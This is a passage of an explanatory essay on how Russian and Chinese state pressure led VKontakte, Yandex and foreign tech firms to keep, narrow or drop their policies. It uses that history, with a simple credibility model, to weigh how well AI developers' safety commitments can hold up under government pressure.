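# State pressure on technology firms in Russia and China, and what it means for AI safety commitments

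## What makes a company's promise credible, and what changes when officials can punish at will?

Technology companies publish policies about how they will behave. A messaging service may promise to keep its users' data from outsiders, and a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) may promise to hold back a model that turns out to be dangerous. Governments sometimes want companies to drop these policies. In Russia and China, officials have had wide freedom to choose which company to punish and how hard. Internet companies in both countries, domestic and foreign, had to decide what to do with their policies years before anyone wrote one about advanced AI. Their decisions are evidence of how well AI developers' safety promises can hold up under government pressure, such as the US government put on American developers in 2025 and 2026.

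In 1672 Charles II stopped repaying his bankers, who had borrowed the money from a large number of small depositors, according to MoneyWeek's *The king's run-in with his bankers*. The default bankrupted many of the bankers, and a fair number spent the rest of their lives in debtors' prisons. Presumably most of them had meant their promises to repay the depositors, but the king's decision made those promises worthless. The parallel with a modern company is loose, since Charles simply kept the money, while an official today is more likely to threaten a company with ruin unless it breaks its word. But in both cases, an outsider judging whether a promise will hold has to consider more than the person who made it.

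A corporate policy is a company's published statement of how it will act. It can be a web page that the company may rewrite at any time or a contract term that a customer can enforce. A safety commitment is an AI developer's published promise about testing, releasing, securing or restricting its models. Many developers gather these promises in a frontier safety framework, "frontier" being the industry's word for the most capable models. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The developer usually names capability thresholds, such as the point at which a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and commits to testing whether a model is getting close. If it is, the developer promises safeguards on how people can use the model and tighter security against theft of its weights, the numbers that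 make up a trained model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

A usage restriction, by contrast, is a term in a contract or policy that bars customers, including governments, from using a model in certain ways. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon concerned two such terms.

### What developers promised in Seoul

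Sixteen companies made a joint set of safety commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories, which include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and one Chinese developer, Zhipu. Each agreed to assess the severe risks of its frontier models before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. Each also agreed to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, explain how it would stay below them, and publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. In the most demanding clause, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds.

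The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lets a signatory change its approach as the science develops, provided it publishes its reasons. It also treats each company's "home government", the government of the country where the company has its headquarters, as a trusted actor. Home governments may help set the thresholds and evaluate the models, and companies should share with them details that they keep from the public. No clause covers a home government that wants the company to drop a commitment.

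The promises are voluntary. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed them in the UK government's announcement but added that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them. There is some discouraging evidence about how well companies keep voluntary promises, even when officials are not attacking them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored sixteen companies on eight commitments that the White House had secured from them in 2023 and 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public documentation of each, up to the end of 2024. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. For the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Some companies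 may be doing more than they disclose, since they may have good reasons to keep quiet about their security.

The frameworks that followed Seoul have a different weakness. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. They found much of the wording too vague for a reader to predict what a company would decide or to determine afterwards whether it had kept its commitment. Competition adds to the problem. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that safety work is a cost rivals can undercut, so when one laboratory relaxes its standards, the others have a market reason to follow. A weakened promise alone is therefore poor evidence of state pressure. Attributing it to the state requires evidence of a demand or threat, and some sign that the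 company changed course because of it.

### Credible commitment

Economists call a promise credible when the promisor will still have reason to keep it after it becomes inconvenient. Other people believe the promise because they can see that the promisor would be worse off breaking it. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, applied this idea to the English Crown before and after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. If a king borrows money and promises to repay it with interest on a certain date, what stops him from keeping it?

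Reputation might make a king repay his debts, since defaulting today will make it harder to borrow later, but that depends on how much he cares about the future. Suppose, with invented numbers, that future loans are worth £10,000 a year to him and that default would save him £50,000 now. If he values each year at 90% of the one before, the future loans are worth 10,000 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = £90,000 to him, and he repays. If a war then threatens his throne and he values each year at only half of the one before, the same loans are worth 10,000 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) = £10,000, and he defaults. North and Weingast think rulers in early modern Europe often faced this choice and reneged when wars put their survival at risk.

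England's Stuart kings broke their financial promises. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. He paid the year's interest but refused to return the principal, and the lenders waited until 1628 for it. In 1640 the government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had placed in the Tower of London for safety, and many bankruptcies followed. The courts gave limited protection because the king could dismiss judges at will, and the Stuarts openly fired chief justices who ruled against them.

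After 1688 the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and the king could no longer dismiss a judge for an unwelcome ruling. Lenders became more willing to lend to the government. Its debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on its long-term loans fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to 3 percent in the 1730s. Private lending grew too, and private interest rates roughly followed the public ones. The effect on private lending bears most directly on companies, because a ruler who can seize property at will makes other people's promises less credible as well as his own. A merchant cannot reliably promise to pay a supplier if the king may seize the merchant's bullion from the Tower.

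Historians disagree about how much of this was due to the Revolution of 1688. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* summarizes the case of critics who hold that the most important reforms came gradually before the Revolution, and that neither interest rates nor the enforcement of property rights improved sharply after it. In *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, Stasavage (2002) makes a more theoretical objection to North and Weingast, who put much weight on veto points, meaning bodies whose consent a government needs before it can act. He argues that veto points can make a government's promises more credible, but whether they do depends on the partisan interests in the society. The objection seems right, and it applies to companies too, because a court or legislature that could protect a firm will do so only if its members have a reason to.

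### Rule of law, rule by law and discretionary pressure

Under the rule of law, people in authority must act within established public norms, and others can hold them legally accountable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016), legal philosophers usually require general rules that are made public in advance and clear enough to follow, and a hearing before an independent tribunal that gives reasons for its decision. A company in such a system can read the rule, estimate the penalty for breaking it, and contest the case.

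Under rule by law, a state has statutes and courts, but its rulers use them to control the population and do not let anyone use them to control the rulers. Modern China is a common example in the literature. The label can mislead, though. Waldron (2019), in *Rule by Law*, argues that a regime that really governs through law accepts a worthwhile discipline. Some legal theorists also prefer to place legal systems on a continuum rather than in two categories. This fits the experience of business better, since the same state may be predictable about customs duties and quite unpredictable about politics.

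Discretionary pressure is pressure by officials who can choose whom to punish, for what and how hard, with little check from courts or fixed rules. The lack of checks is the most important part of this definition. Every modern government gives its officials some discretion, and scholars of administrative law have criticized the idea that discretion is arbitrary by nature. It becomes dangerous to a company when no one can effectively overrule the official. Broad laws that the state seldom enforces increase the danger, because an official can use them against a particular target without needing a new law. North and Weingast describe how the Stuart Crown threatened to enforce regulations that had lain unused for years, and sold exemptions from them.

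Courts in authoritarian states do sometimes protect people. Ginsburg and Moustafa's *The Functions of Courts in Authoritarian Politics* starts from the dilemma that a state strong enough to protect property is also strong enough to take it. Some authoritarian rulers respond by giving courts real autonomy in economic matters, which makes political interference harder and reassures investors. Rulers also use courts to monitor lower officials. But they can control which cases reach which judges, for instance by setting up special security courts. So a company might well win a commercial dispute with a local authority in a country where no judge would protect it from the security service.

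### A simple model of keeping or dropping a policy

The argument so far fits into one inequality. It is an illustration with made-up figures, and no real company's decision is this tidy. A firm keeps a policy if

R > q(1 − j)L

where R is the cost of reversing the policy (lost customers, staff who resign, damages for breach of contract), q is the chance that officials punish the firm for keeping it, L is the loss if they do, and j is the chance that a court stops the punishment before it does its damage.

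Suppose R is $2 billion, L is $10 billion and q is 0.5. Where courts stop four punishments in five, j is 0.8 and the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.2 × $10 billion = $1 billion. This is less than R, so the firm keeps its policy. In a country where j is 0.1, the same firm's expected loss is 0.5 × 0.9 × $10 billion = $4.5 billion. This is more than R, so the firm drops the policy, though its managers may be just as sincere. With these figures, the firm keeps its policy only when j is above 1 − R/(qL) = 0.6.

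Even good courts cannot make a promise credible if breaking it costs the firm almost nothing. Suppose the wording is so loose that the firm could reverse itself for $100 million. The switch then comes at j = 0.98, so the firm gives way even where courts block four punishments in five. The vagueness that Stelling and colleagues found in the frameworks therefore weakens companies' promises, because a company loses little by breaking its word if nobody can tell whether it has.

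The model also implies that officials will often get their way without punishing anyone. A firm that expects to lose $4.5 billion changes its policy before officials punish it, leaving no fine or court case on record. Counting punishments will therefore understate the pressure on firms.

This model leaves out a lot. L is a sum of money, but officials can also threaten people with arrest or bar them from leaving the country, and a founder facing prison isn't weighing one sum of money against another. Firms also usually don't know L. If officials leave the threat vague, cautious managers may act on the worst case they can imagine, which gives officials a reason to stay vague. Some owners share the state's aims and will drop a policy when politely asked, or without being asked.

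The model also leaves out bargaining, which is probably its largest gap. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, argue that states and AI companies can each strengthen or weaken the other, and so are not simply adversaries. A state can restrict a developer's access to electricity or chips and bring antitrust cases against it, but it can also offer subsidies and priority access to chips. A developer can threaten to relocate, or make itself so useful that the state hesitates to hurt it. A firm may therefore give up one policy to protect another, or give one up for a reward without being threatened.

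### Five outcomes

Real firms also have choices besides keeping or dropping a promise. The cases in Russia, China and the United States fall into five outcomes. The examples in the table are hypothetical and concern a messaging company that has promised never to give users' messages to a government.

| Outcome | What happens to the policy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | It survives in substance | The company refuses the demand and goes on operating |
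| Narrowed | Its wording stays while its substance shrinks | The company still promises privacy, but decides that group chats do not count |
| Dropped | The firm gives it up, openly or quietly | The company hands over the messages |
| Kept by leaving | The firm abandons the market to keep it | The company closes its service in that country |
| Taken up by the state | The state makes it a rule of its own | A new statute protects private messages, with exceptions that the state defines |

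Narrowing appeals to a firm under pressure because it may satisfy the officials while customers notice little, in which case the firm avoids most of L and incurs only part of R. It is also the hardest outcome for outsiders to detect. Leaving makes sense mainly for a firm that earns most of its money elsewhere, where customers would punish it for giving in, and a domestic firm seldom has that option.

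When a state makes a company's policy law, the promise may become stronger, since a law can also bind competitors and carry penalties. Bengio and colleagues report that a few jurisdictions have begun to make some AI risk-management practices legal requirements. But once the policy is law, the company no longer decides what it means. Where the rule of law is weak, officials can waive it for a company they favor or use it against one they dislike.

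### Promises that restrain the state and promises that restrain only the firm

Some commitments deny a government something it wants, such as user data or the use of a company's model for a certain kind of surveillance. Others, such as promises to test a model before release or to keep an unsafe one off the market, restrain only the company.

Officials have different reasons to attack each kind of promise. When a company refuses a use or data that someone in government asked for, q is high from the start, and the official gains directly as soon as the company yields. A promise to test models doesn't deny officials anything they want. They may want less testing if they think it slows the country down against a rival, but they may equally want more, because an unsafe model can embarrass or endanger them too. A promise to test is more likely to decay for commercial reasons or to become a state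 rule.

The line between the two is not always clear. A developer that withholds a model from everyone also withholds it from its own government, which may badly want a model that is good at breaking into computers. Securing model weights keeps out thieves, some of whom may work for foreign states, but a home government that wants a copy could come to see that security as an obstacle. Apart from such cases, the Seoul commitments restrain only the firm. The signatories promised to test, to set thresholds and to stop if necessary, but none of them promised in those commitments to refuse a government any particular use.

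## What happened to the policies of Russia's own internet firms, VKontakte and Yandex?

VKontakte and Yandex each had policies that denied Russian officials something they wanted. VKontakte, a social network similar to Facebook, refused to close opposition groups or identify protesters for the security services. Yandex, a search company, told readers that software picked its top headlines without human intervention. VKontakte's founder defied the state in public and lost his company within two and a half years of his first refusal. Yandex's founders preferred to negotiate, and Kremlin-approved owners did not take over their company until 2024.

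### VKontakte under Pavel Durov

Pavel Durov founded VKontakte in 2006. In December 2011, Russians protested against a parliamentary election amid reports of ballot-stuffing, and many organized on his site. The Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's domestic intelligence agency, told him to ban the opposition groups. Durov said he had refused, and he published a copy of the order, according to The Next Web's *Russia's Vkontakte.ru accused of collaborating with secret service to strangle anti-Putin activity* (2013).

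The FSB came back in December 2013. This time it wanted the registration details of the people running VKontakte pages for Euromaidan, the protest movement in Kyiv against Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych. Durov later posted a scan of the letter, which covered 25 pages by the count in Tengrinews' *Russian FSB demanded Ukraine protest group details* (other outlets counted differently). He says he refused again. In March 2014 he also held out against prosecutors who wanted him to close a group run by Alexei Navalny, the opposition politician. "Neither my team nor I are going to engage in political censorship," he wrote, in a post quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Did the Kremlin just 'unfriend' the founder of Russia's Facebook?*

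By then Durov was losing control of the company. He owned only 12% of VKontakte, but in 2012 Mail.ru Group, an internet holding company tied to the billionaire Alisher Usmanov, had let him vote its 40% stake, which gave him a majority. In April 2013, according to Wikipedia's *VK (service)*, the Mirilashvili family sold another 40% to the investment firm United Capital Partners (UCP). Police searched VKontakte's offices the same month. RIA Novosti's *Russian Deputy PM Lends Support To Social Networking Site* (2013) reports that they were investigating a road accident in which a driver had injured a policeman, and that the company replied that Durov neither owned a car nor drove.

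Durov sold his 12% in January 2014. At first he said he wanted to be free of possessions, but Global Voices' *Censorship by Litigation in Russia?* (2014) reports that in April he said he hadn't wanted the FSB to use the stake against him. "Property in Russia is a lever for pressure on its owner," he told a St Petersburg newspaper, according to Institutional Investor's *Kremlin leans on Russian Zuckerberg for Ukraine secrets*. In the inequality R > q(1 − j)L, the sale reduced L, the loss officials could inflict on him. But he also gave up his votes, so he could keep refusing only as long as the other owners let him.

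They let him do so for about three months. In April 2014 the board announced that Durov was no longer chief executive because he had not followed the rules when he withdrew an earlier letter of resignation. He learned of it from the press, according to The Moscow Times' *Vkontakte founder Pavel Durov learns he's been fired through media* (2014).

Durov believed the state was behind his dismissal, and the timing fits, but there is also a commercial explanation. He was fighting UCP for control of Telegram, the messaging app he had started separately. On April 30 he sued several UCP partners in New York, alleging that they had tried to extort the app from him, as The Moscow Times (2014) reported. Shareholders in such a dispute would want him gone whatever the FSB thought. The FSB's demand for data is much better documented than its part in his dismissal, and no public document shows an official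 ordering the board to remove him.

### What VKontakte did with its users' data

The strongest evidence against Durov's account of himself is a letter that may not be genuine. In March 2013 the opposition newspaper Novaya Gazeta reported that it had obtained a letter from him to Vladislav Surkov, then a senior official in the presidential administration. It described several years of cooperation with the FSB and the interior ministry, during which VKontakte had given them the IP addresses, phone numbers and other details of thousands of users. Durov denied writing it, and his former press secretary, Vladislav Tsyplukhin, at first denied everything too. Tsyplukhin then admitted that he had lied to the newspaper and had cooperated with the Kremlin, in order to "defend his employer against unnecessary incursions" (Nechepurenko, 2013, *VKontakte Ex-Spokesman Admits Cooperating With Kremlin*).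 He did not say what the cooperation involved, and his admission makes the letter more believable without proving it genuine.

The letter also contained the argument that blocking opposition groups outright would "shatter users' trust in our network among the active youth", as quoted in The Moscow Times' *Vkontakte Manipulated Web Content to Counter Opposition, Report Says* (2013). If Durov did write this, he was defending the policy on censorship, which users could check, while giving up the one on their data. Members of a group notice the same day that it has gone, but a user whose phone number goes to the police may find out only in court, if ever. Reversing a policy on data therefore does a company much less harm than reversing one on censorship, at least until someone finds out.

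VKontakte's conduct after Durov left fits this pattern, and the evidence for it doesn't depend on a disputed letter. Global Voices' *Russian Social Network VK Claims to Protect Users From Warrantless Surveillance* (2016) reports that in January 2016 the company's press secretary for Ukraine said it released user data only on a court warrant. Two years later the human rights group Agora said the company regularly gave police users' real names, phone numbers, home addresses and login times. By Agora's count, Russian internet users faced 411 criminal cases in 2017, up from 298 the year before, and most concerned posts, reposts and "likes" on VKontakte. Meduza's *Vkontakte says it will reveal statistics about government requests for user data* (2018) compares this with Google, which handed over data in response to fewer than 10% of 648 Russian requests in 2017.

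VKontakte said it reviewed every request carefully and that some had ended up in court. When the politician Maxim Katz asked on Twitter how many it had contested, the company avoided the question and promised more transparency later, according to Global Voices' *Russian social media giant evades hard questions about privacy failures* (2018). Liliya Chanysheva, an activist in Navalny's organization, sued the company for disclosing her data. Police had cited two federal laws to justify collecting the data, but her lawyer argued that both laws allowed this only for investigations within police authority, according to East-West Digital News' *How Vkontakte cooperates with Russian law enforcement and secret service agencies*.

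In August 2018 VKontakte's parent, Mail.ru Group, publicly condemned the prosecutions and asked parliament to pardon people convicted over harmless posts, likes and reposts, as The Moscow Times' *Mail.ru asks government to stop prosecuting social media posts* (2018) reported. VKontakte also let users hide their accounts from everyone but confirmed friends. Its managers could still criticize state policy in public in 2018, and they tried to give the police less to look at, but they don't seem to have felt able to refuse police requests. The promise about warrants belongs under "narrowed" because the company kept saying it examined each request while, if Agora is right, the protection this gave users shrank to almost nothing.

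State-linked owners came later. Mail.ru Group renamed itself VK in 2021, and the insurer Sogaz bought control of it that December. Ranking Digital Rights' *VK Co Ltd* describes Sogaz as state-held and lists Yuri Kovalchuk, a close ally of President Vladimir Putin, among VK's most powerful shareholders. The new chief executive, Vladimir Kiriyenko, is the son of Putin's deputy chief of staff.

VKontakte also stopped refusing to censor. *Not OK on VK* (2023), a study by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, compared the network's search results in Canada, Ukraine and Russia for 708,346 Wikipedia article titles in April and May 2023. Users in Russia could not see 94,942 videos, 1,569 community pages and 787 personal accounts that were visible elsewhere. Many of the missing pages belonged to independent news organizations or critics of the war in Ukraine. Searches in Russia for communities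 or people using words such as "gay" or "LGBT" returned no results. In the eight months after the invasion of February 2022, the rate of takedown orders rose thirtyfold.

VK's notices on blocked pages cited 303 legal cases, so VK did much of the blocking to comply with formal orders. One case dates from 2015, a year after Durov left and long before Sogaz became an owner in 2021. The change of owners therefore cannot have started the censorship, though it may have removed any reluctance VK still had.

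### Yandex and the golden share

Yandex launched its search engine in 1997 and its news service, Yandex.News, in 2004. Software grouped articles from partner outlets into stories, then ranked the stories by how often other outlets cited them, how new they were and how much information they contained. Yandex displayed the top five above the search box on its homepage. A company executive said that about 20 million people a day saw them by 2017.

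The Kremlin took an interest in Yandex after Russia's war with Georgia in August 2008. Officials disliked the online coverage, and Surkov came to Yandex's headquarters with a list of questions about how its news service worked. According to Mironenko's *Yandex*, the company was already in difficulty. It wanted to sell shares in the United States, officials were complaining that its shareholders were too Western, and Usmanov had tried to buy a large stake. Arkady Volozh, Yandex's co-founder and chief executive, brought in a former head of the presidential administration as a go-between.

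The two sides settled on a golden share, a tiny holding that carries a veto. In spring 2009 Yandex sold one to Sberbank, the state-controlled savings bank, for one euro. The share let Sberbank block any deal that would give one owner more than 25% of the company. It gave the bank no say over headlines or user data, and the bank could also use it to keep out a Kremlin-friendly billionaire. Yandex listed on the Nasdaq exchange in New York in 2011. In its prospectus, it warned investors about financial groups in Russia "seeking to obtain control through the exercise of economic or political influence" (quoted in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Yandex's Balancing Act and the Sovereign Runet Bill*).

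### The law on news aggregators

In 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea, officials turned against Yandex's news service. Its software put reports from Russian and Ukrainian outlets side by side in a single story, where one headline called people separatists and the next called the same people defenders. Tatyana Isaeva, who ran the service, later said that nobody had prepared it for information warfare. Yandex split its sources by country and ranked each country's outlets higher for readers there. This was an editorial choice, which Isaeva said the company made because the page had become unusable.

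Putin said in April that Yandex had developed under Western influence, and its shares fell 20%. Volozh added German Gref, Sberbank's chief executive, to the board. In May Putin's spokesman called for Yandex.News to register as a mass media outlet, which would have put it under Roskomnadzor, the state communications regulator.

Parliament used a different method in June 2016, when it passed a law on news aggregators. *Codes of conduct for algorithmic news recommendation* (Daucé and Loveluck, 2021) explains that any aggregator with more than a million daily visitors became legally responsible for what it displayed, and risked heavy fines, unless the item came from an outlet registered with Roskomnadzor. This made every unregistered source a liability for Yandex, although the law did not order it to remove any of them. When the law took effect on January 1, 2017, the BBC's Russian service, the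 exiled news site Meduza and the independent site Mediazona all disappeared from Yandex.News.

Volozh had told a radio journalist, Alexander Plyushchev, that he would close the news aggregator if the law passed. Parliament softened the bill a little, and he kept the service open. Isaeva left, and told Meduza that it is hard to see why anyone needs an aggregator if the news is reduced to one viewpoint.

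On March 26, 2017, Navalny's supporters held the largest protests in years, but the story never reached Yandex's top five headlines while the protests were under way, according to a newspaper report cited in The Moscow Times' *How a new law is making it difficult for Russia's news aggregators* (2025). Navalny accused Yandex of manually meddling with the results on state orders. Yandex admitted it had "lagged behind the picture of the day" and blamed the shrinking list of sources.

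Yandex still had some bargaining power. In August 2019 members of parliament attacked it over a misleading story about a ban on old vehicles, and one phoned Elena Bunina, its chief executive in Russia, to ask her to revise the algorithm. The company threatened to shut down its news service.

### How narrow the headlines became

To measure the result, Daucé and Loveluck wrote a program that recorded the homepage headlines every two hours throughout June 2020, collecting 3,011 items. All of them came from just 14 of the 7,107 sources then listed in Yandex's public database, and the same 14 supplied every headline when the researchers extended the collection to December. The five state-owned outlets accounted for about 37% of the June items, with the news agency RIA Novosti well ahead of the rest. The others were mostly private publications whose owners had replaced or reorganized their editorial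 staff in the preceding years. The researchers ran their program from a server in France, but found no difference when they checked the page from Russia.

Some concentration of news sources is normal. American studies of Google News also found that a few outlets dominate, but hundreds of smaller ones appear there at least occasionally. No smaller outlet appeared on Yandex's homepage in seven months.

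It is harder to say who caused this. Daucé and Loveluck have no figures from before 2017, so they can't show how much difference the law made. The law also doesn't explain why there were only 14 outlets, since many other newspapers and broadcasters were presumably registered too. One innocent explanation is that the software rewarded outlets that others cite. Ten of the 14 were also among the 14 most cited Russian media that month, according to rankings the researchers reproduce, while only five were among the 14 most shared on social networks. In a media system full of loyal outlets, ranking by citations would produce loyal headlines without anyone at Yandex intervening. Officials had learned to exploit the software as early as 2014, when a company owned by the Moscow city government fed flattering stories about the mayor to dozens of obscure websites, which reworded them so that Yandex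 would count them as separate reports. Daucé and Loveluck concluded in 2021 that no one could yet demonstrate outright censorship inside Yandex.News.

Later evidence contradicted the company. Marin (2023), in *How the Kremlin Subjugated Yandex*, reports that a leak of the service's source code and an investigation by Meduza confirmed that the homepage used an approved list of outlets, which someone at Yandex had evidently drawn up or accepted. The company's page about its ranking principles was still online in April 2022. The wording of the neutral ranking policy had not changed, but by then little of the policy remained in practice.

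### Search results

The law on aggregators didn't cover search, which is a separate product. In April 2020, some users who searched Yandex for Navalny saw overwhelmingly negative material. Yandex called the results a mistake, blamed an experimental feature and removed it, according to Meduza's *Yandex says its experimental search results trashing Alexey Navalny were 'a mistake'* (2020).

A better-controlled comparison of Google and Yandex is possible for September 2021, when a Moscow court ordered both to stop displaying results for the phrase "Smart Voting." Navalny's team ran the Smart Voting project to tell voters which candidate in their district had the best chance of beating the ruling party's. For *A story of (non)compliance, bias, and conspiracies*, Makhortykh, Urman and Wijermars (2022) used software that imitates a person browsing to collect each search engine's top ten results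 between September 10 and 20, a period that included the election. Because both companies had received the same order at the same time, differences between their results are some evidence about the companies themselves.

Neither Google nor Yandex obeyed the court order literally, and Yandex's representatives said it was unclear what the court wanted them to do. But Google kept linking to Smart Voting's own website, which Roskomnadzor had blocked on September 7, while Yandex returned links to the Navalny team's pages on only one of the eleven days. About half the results on each engine were neutral. Nearly all the rest on Google favored Smart Voting, while on Yandex supportive pages never exceeded 30% and were always outnumbered by hostile ones. Some of the hostile pages repeated officials' claims that the Pentagon was behind the project.

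Yandex had a legal reason to remove the links, because Russian law forbids search engines to list blocked sites, but that doesn't explain the slant among the pages that remained. Makhortykh and colleagues note that an earlier study had found no substantial difference between the two engines' sources, and cite Kravets and Toepfl, who found Yandex's results more politically biased than Google's during periods of political contention. The studies suggest that the gap opened over time and was widest when the government cared most. They cannot show whether an engineer adjusted anything. After the invasion of Ukraine, DFRLab's *Yandex suppresses Ukraine war information for Russian internet users* (2022) found that Yandex was promoting state media in its results and demoting or removing pages critical of the Kremlin.

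### The Public Interest Foundation and the FSB's demands for data

The golden share prevented disputes over Yandex's ownership for about ten years. In October 2018 Sberbank proposed to buy up to 30% of the company, and presented this as protection against other influential people who wanted it. Lawmakers then drafted a bill to limit foreign holdings in important Russian internet companies, and its author was open about targeting Yandex.

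Volozh negotiated again, and in November 2019 Yandex announced that a Public Interest Foundation with an eleven-seat board would take over the golden share from Sberbank. The foundation could block any transaction that gave one owner more than 10% of Yandex; the previous threshold was 25%. It could also nominate two directors and veto decisions that affected national security, including some about Russians' personal data and the company's intellectual property. In return, the bill was dropped. Investors kept their shares, and Yandex could go on operating abroad.

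In 2019 the FSB demanded encryption keys for Yandex's email and file-storage services. Yandex objected that it could obey the law without endangering users' privacy. Officials then indicated that the two sides had reached an understanding, but its terms remain secret, so outsiders can't tell whether Yandex kept or narrowed its policy on user privacy. Konttinen, Reiter and Dmitriev (2023) report in *User X with driver Y traveled from point A to point B* that a government order gave the FSB round-the-clock access to data on Yandex taxi rides from September 1, 2023, possibly including rides outside Russia.

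### War and sale

Lev Gershenzon, who had led the development of Yandex.News in its early years, was abroad when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. On March 1 he wrote on Facebook that at least 30 million Russians were looking at a Yandex homepage that showed no war, dead soldiers or bombed cities, and he called the company "a key element in hiding information about the war". *Digital Authoritarianism in the Making* (Daucé, Loveluck and Musiani, 2025) quotes the post at length.

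Yandex sold Yandex.News and its main homepage to VK, Durov's former company, and from August 2022 the old address redirected visitors to a VK site. The policy of neutral headlines therefore counts as "dropped". The sale did not keep the promise to users, who then received their headlines from a state-linked owner. It might still be called a kind of leaving, since Yandex stopped publishing headlines it could no longer defend.

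Gershenzon and about twenty former colleagues tried to continue the original policy elsewhere. In August 2022 they launched The True Story, an aggregator that drew on both registered and banned outlets. Roskomnadzor blocked it within four days. By November it had about 20,000 subscribers on Telegram.

Volozh came under European Union sanctions, resigned his posts and stayed in Israel. In August 2023 he publicly called the war a "barbaric invasion". His Dutch holding company was by then trying to sell the Russian business, which produced about 95% of its revenue. Sergey Kiriyenko, Putin's deputy chief of staff and the father of VK's chief executive, oversaw the search for buyers. In February 2024 the parties announced a price of 475 billion rubles, about $5.2 billion. Yandex's shares were worth just over a trillion rubles at the time, but Russian rules required sellers from countries that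 Moscow called unfriendly to accept at least 50% less than market value.

According to Mironenko, a fund for up to 50 Russian managers took 35% of Yandex, and the rest went to a subsidiary of the oil company Lukoil and three little-known investors, one of whom had worked with companies controlled by Kovalchuk. The buyers used a closed fund that does not have to disclose its beneficiaries, so outsiders may never learn who owns the company.

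One more policy was dropped in October 2026, when Yandex changed the license agreement for its web browser. Since 2013 the company had told users in the agreement that the browser collected information without linking it to a particular person. The new version does not mention anonymity and refers to processing personal data, including IP addresses and browsing activity. It also removes the passage about opting out by switching features off, according to Meduza's *Russian tech giant Yandex removes all references to anonymity* (2026). Yandex clearly dropped the policy, but there is little basis for blaming the state, because no one has reported an official demand. Yandex may have wanted the data for advertising, or its lawyers may have decided that the old wording was untrue.

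### Did the concessions buy time or invite the next demand?

Yandex's managers had a case for compromise. Volozh said that the Russian state exists and has its own agenda, and "we develop around it". In 2022 Tigran Khudaverdyan, then the managing director, promised staff "not to sacrifice all of us for a moment of glory" and compared Yandex's services to electricity and running water. Many employees found this unacceptable and left. But he had a point, because if Yandex had shut down in protest, millions of people would have lost services they used every day, and the war would have gone on.

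The concessions on ownership seem to have given Yandex more time. Of the three big Russian internet companies of the 2000s, Rambler and Mail.ru had passed to businessmen close to the Kremlin by about 2009, and Marin calls Yandex the only truly independent one left. After issuing the golden share, Yandex sold stock in New York, and its revenue grew from 60 billion rubles in 2015 to 218 billion in 2020. It also won an antitrust dispute with Google in Russia. Durov, who made no public concessions, was out of VKontakte in under three years. The comparison is imperfect because Durov had quarreled with his shareholders and Volozh hadn't.

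Yandex did concede more each time, from a veto over 25% stakes to a veto over 10% stakes and two directors. But the state may have demanded more anyway, as it did of everyone after 2012 and again after 2014. A fairer test is whether a concession gave officials a tool that they later used. There is no public sign that Sberbank ever used its veto to change a Yandex policy. When the company was sold, the government relied on wartime rules about foreign sellers, which would have applied to Yandex with or without a golden share.

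The news service fits the more pessimistic reading. Once Yandex agreed to show only registered outlets, officials could use registration to control which outlets reached the homepage. In February 2022 they needed no new law to keep independent reporting on the war out of the top five. Volozh could have closed the service in 2016, as he had said he would. Readers might have moved to a rival aggregator with the same restrictions, but the state would have lost five headlines on the most valuable page of the Russian internet.

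The independence that Yandex secured in 2009 helped it grow, but growth also made it easier to pressure. During those years it expanded into taxis, food delivery and much else, and Daucé and Loveluck report that some observers thought it avoided conflict in order to protect these businesses. Each new business gave officials something more to threaten, so Yandex had more to lose by refusing a demand, while the harm it suffered from giving way on headlines hardly changed.

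## What did foreign firms do when Russia and China demanded exceptions?

Yandex earned nearly all its revenue in Russia and could hardly leave. Google, Apple and Yahoo earned most of theirs elsewhere, and all three had told customers that they cared about free expression or privacy. Telegram, which Pavel Durov ran from abroad after losing VKontakte, told users that it had never given a government any of their data. Google, Apple, Yahoo and Telegram could in principle have refused a demand from Russia or China and accepted the loss of one market. Some did, but in September 2021 Google and Apple gave in within hours after Russian agents threatened to jail their employees.

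### The voting app

Alexei Navalny's team published its Smart Voting recommendations through a mobile app and a website. On August 19, 2021, Roskomnadzor ordered Apple and Google to disable the app in Russia because of its links to Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation, which a Moscow court had outlawed that June. Meduza (2021) reports that by September 16 the regulator was threatening massive fines because both companies had ignored the order for four weeks.

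Interfax's *Smart Voting app removed from Google Play and App Store* (2021) reported that representatives of Apple and Google attended a meeting at the Federation Council, the upper house of parliament, on Thursday, the day before voting was to start. They could not say what their employers would do. Fortune (2021) reported that Vasily Piskarev, who headed a parliamentary committee on foreign interference, said the companies' staff could face criminal charges.

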